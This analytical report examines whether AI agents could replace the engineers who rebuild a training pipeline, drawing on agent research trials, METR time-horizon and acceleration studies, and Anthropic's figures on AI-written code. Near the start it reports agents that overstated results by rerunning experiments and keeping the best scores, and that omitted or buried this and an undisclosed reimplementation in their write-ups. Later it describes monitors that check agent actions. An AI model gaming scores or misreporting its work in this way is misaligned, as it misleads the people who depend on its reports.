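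Both agents overstated their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. If identical runs vary by chance with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points too high on average, even if the method does nothing. Both models recognised this in their transcripts. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Both agents also explained at length mechanisms that had hardly any effect, and they barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

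A group without experienced researchers could easily believe such a report. With a modest amount of extra computing, it could check the result by running the final method and the baseline several more times, using random starting points the agent did not choose, and comparing the averages.

Newer models' results are more relevant to a rebuild, because those models had probably learned the answer in training. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had more recent training data and showed signs of having memorised the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO, but its write-up did not mention this. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. Owen and Bye then gave Fable 5 the paper's text. None of these attempts matched the original result. PaperBench had shown a similar gap between writing a method's code and reproducing its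 results.

The study covers only one method, and SDPO is a demanding comparison because published methods are the few ideas that worked. Even a good human researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours might fail to match one. Agents are also improving quickly. Scores on PostTrainBench, which gives agents a target but no starting code, rose from 9.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% with Opus 4.6 in roughly six months, according to *ImportAI 449* (2026).

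### Two open research questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents research questions with no score to improve, unlike Epoch AI's task. It used the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents could not have found the answers online or memorised them. An agent wrote a paper on each question, and the original researchers, who had spent months on the same problem, graded it as conference reviewers would.

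One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike what it was built for. Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw harness, and had six days, including an extension, $3,000 for model fees, and a separate budget for GPUs.

The agents completed all the engineering. They set up and repaired GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments, and wrote code that reproduced every result in their papers. In one run, four rented GPU machines kept crashing, and the agent traced the problem to a missing system directory. People stepped in to fix one bug in the harness, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve of their co-authors whether the agents would get stuck on errors they could not resolve. Eleven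 answered, and nine of them expected that to happen.

Yet the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They did find a few minor results interesting, and both said that the agents' initial ideas resembled their own. The agents then tested those ideas badly:

- **They gave up too early.** The agent working on personas planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five.
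- **They relied on weak experiments.** Both agents rejected promising ideas after trials on small data sets that they had made up or picked by hand.
- **They concluded too much.** After a few signals failed to detect unusual data, one agent took this as evidence that no signal inside the model would work. The reviewer called this "a huge leap".
- **They did not act on criticism.** The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the flaws that the human experts later named. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and never redesigned the study.

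Both agents left more than half of their budget for model fees unspent, so more money alone would probably not have helped. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw nearly all the same failures.

Unlike the agents in Epoch AI's test, these agents didn't misrepresent their data. They dropped claims that their experiments failed to support, and one caught a statistical error that had briefly made its findings appear reversed. They were different models from the ones Epoch AI tested, and they had no single score to inflate.

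Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question, and one outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. But human bias alone is unlikely to explain the rejections, because in the agents' self-reviews, a helper agent that saw only the finished paper never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision. The models' age is a better reason for caution, because several stronger ones have come out since.

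Originality matters less to a group rebuilding a pipeline than to a NeurIPS reviewer. Agents' tendency to reject ideas after weak experiments could do more harm than a lack of originality. An agent looking for a lost data filter might test the right one on a tiny model, see no benefit and discard it. The Olmo team had to change how it measured its small trial models for this reason.

### Time horizons and tasks that need judgement

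METR measures progress with the time horizon, usually at a 50% success rate. It estimates how long each task takes a human expert, lets the model attempt the tasks, and fits a logistic curve to the results, as METR explains. One way to write such a curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that a model has a horizon of 16 hours and that b is 1. It then succeeds on 80% of tasks that take a person four hours, and on 20% of those that take 64 hours. To succeed 99% of the time, it would have to keep to tasks of about ten minutes.

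The 99% horizon would be the most useful for work that nobody checks, but METR can't measure it. Measuring it would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with hardly any grading errors, according to METR (2026).

METR updated its measurements on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold in a year. METR originally estimated a doubling time of about seven months for models released from 2019 to early 2025, or a little over threefold growth in a year.

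Outside analysts have found the trend in time horizons more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But an error in those times as large as the usual difference between two people would change a horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a 16-hour horizon could really be 7 or 37 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so some of the early growth in horizons was easier to achieve than it looked. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, so this objection matters less for recent models.

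The larger uncertainty is which kinds of work the horizon describes. The November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including some with no automatic check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, describes two tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

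Models are improving at these tasks too. METR rates the test designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. The bar is presumably lower than the level at which the designs would be really useful. Matt Putz, a co-author of the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. A few human ratings on a coarse scale aren't enough to estimate a doubling time.

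OpenAI reported in November that its models also did worse on real jobs from its employees than on METR's original tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tried six models on real work at Epoch AI, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap. Analysts' estimates of METR's 80% horizon, derived from the models' results on other benchmarks, are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, performance on real work would lag by about a year and a half. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly than the estimates between June and October, so the gap may be widening. His comparison combines measurements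 made in different ways, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

Even a correct time horizon would not measure every part of a rebuild. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most human projects that last for months require people to work together. A pipeline team, for instance, has to decide whether to change its data, hardware or training code when the three are incompatible.

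### Patches that pass the tests

Software tests don't cover everything that matters to maintainers. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026) found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written patches that pass the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified. The researchers showed 296 patches to four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. On average, the share of patches the maintainers would merge was 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests.

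Maintainers sometimes reject good human patches, so the researchers also had them review human-written patches and adjusted the figures to allow for this. Maintainers rejected AI patches for reasons that included poor code quality, damage to unrelated code, and failure to do the main job.

Some of these reasons matter less for a rebuild. A group that wants one trained model can accept untidy code, but not a patch that doesn't work or breaks something else, so the 50% figure probably overstates how many patches would harm such a group. On *InfraDev*, however, about a third of the patches that passed the official tests failed the hidden probes, which checked only what the code did, not its style.

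METR doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit, because the agents had no chance to revise their patches after feedback, as a human contributor would. The agents were also from mid-2024 to late 2025, and a current agent with a good reviewer would probably do much better. But a group that has lost its engineers also lacks reviewers, so it would have to use a second agent or stricter tests instead.

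### Which unpublished choices an agent could recover

Rebuilding a known system takes less invention than advancing one. A group rebuilding a system knows that a model of a certain quality is possible, and it can start from a public recipe. If it never finds some of the unpublished improvements, it can still finish with a weaker or more expensive model. For example, if the missing improvements would have halved the compute needed, a group with twice the compute would reach the same quality without them.

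The effects of many choices also show up quickly. An agent that tries a new learning rate can watch the loss and stop the run within minutes or hours if the curve looks worse than the baseline's. If the design is close to Olmo 3, the agent can compare the curve with the public training logs.

Current agents can be better than experts at this kind of search. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight unpublished problems typical of frontier AI research. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate agent wrote the code in every run. Each run could use up to 40 hours of H100 time. Sherburn measured how much computing time a model needed to match the best human expert's score on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much as the expert (a multiplier of 2.3), at about a thirtieth of the cost per run. At that rate, it would need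 about 17 GPU-hours for a result that took an expert 40.

The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. The problems are also fixed in advance, so the model doesn't have to decide what is worth studying. Recovering a lost setting is often similar, because the group knows which part of the pipeline is performing badly and has a score for it. So the result is better evidence about this work than the rejected NeurIPS papers are, as long as the experiments are small.

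Some choices can't be settled with small experiments. A mid-training mixture may lower the loss and still leave a model that RL cannot improve, as several agents discovered on *SINGULARITY-BENCH*. The group has to run both stages to find out, and then has to separate a real improvement from chance. A common statistical rule gives the number of runs it needs for each of two versions:

n ≈ 16 × (σ / δ)²

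where σ is the standard deviation between identical runs and δ is the size of the improvement. With that many runs, the test has about an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If both σ and δ are one percentage point, the group needs 16 runs of each version. At 100 GPU-hours per run, one comparison takes 3,200 GPU-hours, more than Epoch AI gave each agent for its whole project. Detecting half a point would take four times as many.

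An agent can write the code for such a comparison in minutes, but the training still takes GPU time. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology about the results of Kirgis and colleagues, lists compute among the limits that could slow AI research even if agents gained better judgement. Good judgement saves compute by ruling out ideas that are not worth testing, which experienced engineers have learned to recognise from earlier runs.

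The most expensive choices are those that matter only at full scale, such as the limits that keep RL stable over a long run with a very large model. A group can seldom afford to try several values, so it would have to rely on the agent's judgement where that judgement has the least evidence behind it. The group could reduce this risk by using published settings wherever possible and training a series of progressively larger models, so that each run differs only a little from one that worked.

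## What do developers' reports of AI-written code show about replacing engineers?

AI developers use agents on their own training software every day, so their records should show how much of the engineers' work agents have taken over. Anthropic has published these figures about its own code and staff:

| Period in 2026 | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| May | More than 80% | Lines merged into production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude |
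| September | More than 90% | Contributions to the codebase that Claude wrote |
| April to June | 8 times the 2024 level | Lines merged per engineer per day |
| July to September | More than 45 times the 2024 level | Code contributed per engineer per day |
| August | 26% | AI research and development work that Claude "leads" |

The figures up to June come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The later code figures come from a brief on the Chinese financial site 金融界, *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), which attributes them to a securities filing. The 26% comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

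Claude's share of merged code was in the low single digits until early 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent. The May figure is probably a little low, because Anthropic can't trace every line and some of the lines it doesn't credit to Claude came from other automatic tools. The company's leaders had already put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code. The rise from 80% to 90% may therefore partly reflect a change in what Anthropic counted.

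A rough calculation suggests that hand-written code has almost disappeared. If output per engineer is 45 times what it was in 2024 and Claude wrote just over 90% of it, the remainder is about four times what an engineer contributed in 2024. Engineers are unlikely to be typing four times as much as they did then, so most of the remainder is probably generated code, or Claude's work that the count missed.

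None of these figures covers the training pipeline alone. Anthropic's codebase also contains products such as Claude Code, so the filing's 90% could be accurate whether Claude wrote nearly all of the training software or much less.

### What it means for Claude to "lead"

The 26% figure is more relevant to replacement because it measures who does a task, not who typed the code. Anthropic rated tasks on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). AL4 seems to be the level that counts as leading. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes it as work in which AI does most of the task from a high-level instruction and a person only supervises.

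Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into a tree of 542 kinds of task, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned a rating. By August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, but did none of the work fully autonomously. More than 90% of the work was rated as collaboration or higher.

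Claude rated its own role, using records that may overstate it. Logs capture all of an agent's commands but may not show an engineer's decision, made over lunch, to drop an experiment. The total also hides large differences between fields. If training infrastructure made up a tenth of the work, Claude could lead all or none of it and the overall figure could still be 26%.

Other developers' accounts are harder to compare. OpenAI, Alibaba and Mirendil have each described a single project (respectively, post-training a small model, reproducing a paper and pre-training a coding model). Google's published results for Gemini 3.1 Pro are from benchmark tasks, not the company's own code. A company can choose which project to announce, so one good result doesn't show what share of ordinary work agents could do.

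### Why 45 times the code is not 45 times the progress

Engineers also plan experiments, interpret results, talk to colleagues and wait for training runs, and faster coding doesn't shorten any of that. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about programs that speed up only in part, gives the overall effect:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that goes to the faster part, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If coding took half the time and became 45 times as fast, the overall speed-up would be 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/45), or just under 2. Even if coding were instant, the overall speed would only double. This example illustrates a bottleneck and is not an estimate for Anthropic, because the half is an assumption and the 45 measures the amount of code, not the speed of writing it.

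Amdahl's law assumes that the mix of work stays the same. If every project still needed the same proportion of code, engineers who finished projects twice as fast would produce twice as much code, not 45 times as much. Anthropic's staff must therefore be producing code that they would once have left unwritten, or using many more lines for the same purpose. In one example of the former, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer thought this work would have taken a person four years.

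Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, tried to work out what so much code implies about research. His analysis dates from July, when the latest figure was 8 times. In its simplest form,

researcher uplift = Mᵃ

where M is how many times as much code people produce and a is the share of their time that coding used to take. With M = 8 and a = 0.5, the uplift is about 2.8, meaning that a researcher gets as much done as if every activity, from thinking to typing, went 2.8 times as fast.

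This version assumes that additional code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. Kwa also used a more general model in which a number, σ, sets how well it does so. He found that σ hardly matters when M is 8. The same equations are much less certain at 45:

| How well code makes up for other work | Uplift from 8 times the code | Uplift from 45 times the code |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly (σ = 0.5) | 2.7 | 3.7 |
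| Moderately (σ = 1) | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| Well (σ = 2) | 2.9 | 12.2 |

The 3.7 figure would require AI to make coding itself about 550 times as fast, which is hard to believe. So either more code is quite a good substitute for other work, or much of the new code is less valuable than the old.

Kwa also considered the second possibility. In an early-2025 METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Claude's code is 1.8 times as long as a person's, 8 times the code is equivalent to about 4.4 times as much human-written code, and the uplift falls to 2.1. People also ask agents for tools and tests they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Kwa still thought the uplift at Anthropic was probably above 2, and put it at about 2.5.

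His colleague Nate Rush argued that the real increase is nearer 2.5 times if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value. Kwa's formula then gives an uplift of only 1.6. Others who replied to the analysis pointed out that much of the new code probably goes into products and does little for research. One engineer wrote that his team now tests more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

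If only a third of the 45-fold increase is real, as in Rush's example, the simple formula gives an uplift of 3.9 instead of 6.7. That would still be large, but it depends on guesses about the discount and the share of time that coding used to take. The count of engineers adds some uncertainty because it includes anyone who contributed code in the past twelve months, whether or not they work on research.

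Research doesn't speed up as much as researchers do either, because they need compute to test their ideas. Kwa cites a rule of thumb in which research speed depends on labour to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. With the same compute, an uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast.

### What engineers say about their own speed

Surveying employees avoids the problem of measuring output by lines of code. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with it as without any AI. Anthropic considers a large gain plausible but expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

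Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to define more precisely what it means by such a speed-up and, preferably, to have an outside party run the survey. METR (2026) had already concluded, in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

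In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, with AI allowed on a random selection of tasks. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but they actually took 19% longer with it, according to METR's post on the trial (reproduced in full in habryka, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The tools were far weaker than today's, and many of the developers had little practice with them, so the measured slowdown is out of date. The gap between the developers' estimates and their measured times is still a reason to distrust surveys that ask developers how much AI speeds them up.

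METR tried to repeat the study, but developers had become reluctant to work without AI. In METR (2026), an update from February, 30% to 50% of the developers said they were withholding some tasks from the study because they didn't want to do them unaided. These were probably the tasks on which AI helped most, so METR regards its new estimate as a lower bound. METR also tried to set an upper bound using 5,305 transcripts of its staff's work with Claude Code.

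Neither approach gives a reliable number for late 2026. Randomised trials work less well as more people refuse to work without the tools, though that refusal is weak evidence that the tools help. By autumn, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting an uplift of about 12 times, according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

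METR, an outside team, has since studied the progress of the models themselves. It had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal figures for benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

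The public part of the case relies on an index that combines the scores of Anthropic's models on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable ways to analyse the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR suggests this result may differ because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

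METR found that growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI's share of the 0.9 increase is 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.7. AI alone would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure.

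Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it from METR's report. METR also found no clear bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR itself did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The public therefore has some evidence that progress is faster, but to explain why, it has to rely on the judgement of people who saw more of the evidence.

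Doubled progress would mean that researchers have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, reasons as follows:

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. Compute has not grown unusually fast, so methods must be improving two to three times as fast as before.
2. Better methods come from both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments have not sped up, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
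3. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more labour. Her rough estimate for today is about 10 times.

Her estimate is close to the 12 times that staff report, and the 6.7 from Kwa's simple formula falls within the range in her second step. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Cotra and Kwa both assume that two inputs matter about equally, and neither assumption is supported by much data. The estimates do show that very large gains for individual researchers are compatible with only a doubling of overall progress.

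The doubling is only indirect evidence about a group rebuilding a pipeline. It describes how fast a company with a working pipeline, a large cluster and experienced staff improves its models. A new group would have none of these at first and might spend its early months on problems that Anthropic solved years ago.

### Did Anthropic understate the acceleration?

Anthropic's surveys may exaggerate what AI does, but METR complained that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, said too little. The public version stated that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above 2 was plausible. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading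 indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The factor matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. The company crosses it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, if AI could plausibly be the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

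In early November, Anthropic said in its filing that it might be about to reach the threshold. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in either number, and it has no practical effect on how quickly anyone could build a pipeline. But the dispute shows that a developer can leave uncertainty out of its public statements even when its private analysis includes it. In this case, the public wording made AI's contribution look smaller.

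### What people still do

People at Anthropic still choose the goals. According to *When AI builds itself*, an engineer no longer has to say how to solve a problem, but Claude is much weaker at deciding which problems to work on, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach.

One of the company's tests suggests how large the weakness is. The company took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a person had taken a wrong direction, and asked models what they would do next without showing them what happened afterwards. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestions to the person's choice in 64% of cases, up from 51% for Claude Opus 4.5 five months earlier. But on another 127 moments in which the person had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A model that replaced the person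 would have improved on some of the mistakes but also given up many good decisions. The strongest model in the test dates from April, so current models may do better.

People also review code, and at Anthropic review has become a bottleneck. Fiona Fung, who manages two of the company's product teams, said in June that "Coding is no longer the bottleneck" (Richmond, 2026, *Anthropic Technical Expert*). An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change. Anthropic estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat service. This is useful because the company's engineers had missed those bugs, but people or other tests would still need to find the other two thirds.

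Anthropic similarly divides the work of checking what agents do on its systems between automatic monitors and people. In August, one monitor blocked about one in every 47,000 of more than a billion agent actions. Another flags around 100,000 transcripts a week and passes only the 50 or so most urgent to a person. A new group that let agents run its cluster would need similar monitors and someone who could judge the most urgent cases.

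Claude can do much of the investigation when something breaks. After a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude a brief description of the problem and access to the cluster. In about two hours, Claude found the debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix, which would normally take two to three days. Anthropic chose this example, and an engineer had already recognised the incident and decided what access to give Claude.

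The reports give little sign that teams have shrunk. *When AI builds itself* gives no team sizes. Cotra's calculation assumes that Anthropic's human workforce is still growing at roughly its old rate, and she attributes the faster progress to AI on top of that growth. METR's staff saw headcount data, but the published summaries do not break it down by team.

However, growing teams are not evidence that agents can't replace engineers, because a company racing its rivals will usually use a productivity gain to make more progress rather than to cut staff. A group rebuilding an older pipeline has a fixed goal, so it could use the same gain to work with a smaller team. If ten engineers with agents can do what thirty did without them, Anthropic might keep thirty and move faster, while the rebuilding group might hire only ten.

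Anthropic's experience is a weaker guide to how far below ten the number could go, because Claude has always worked there with experts and in an existing codebase. When Claude writes a new data loader, the old one provides an example and a way to test the result, and the engineer who asked for it knows roughly how fast it should be. The agents on *InfraDev* also worked in existing code, but without such an engineer, and about a third of the patches that passed the official tests were wrong.

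The same help contributes to Anthropic's figure for Claude's success rate on its most open-ended tasks, which reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. A session counts as a success if another Claude model judges that Claude clearly finished the job without needing correction. Staff choose which problems to give Claude, and they probably withhold some that they expect it to fail at. In the remaining 24% of sessions, an expert was there to correct Claude or take over.

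Anthropic also reports that its staff have had to correct, redirect or replace Claude mid-task less and less often over the past year. A group without engineers could not make these interventions, so a separate figure for how often training infrastructure work needs them would be more useful to it than any count of lines of code.
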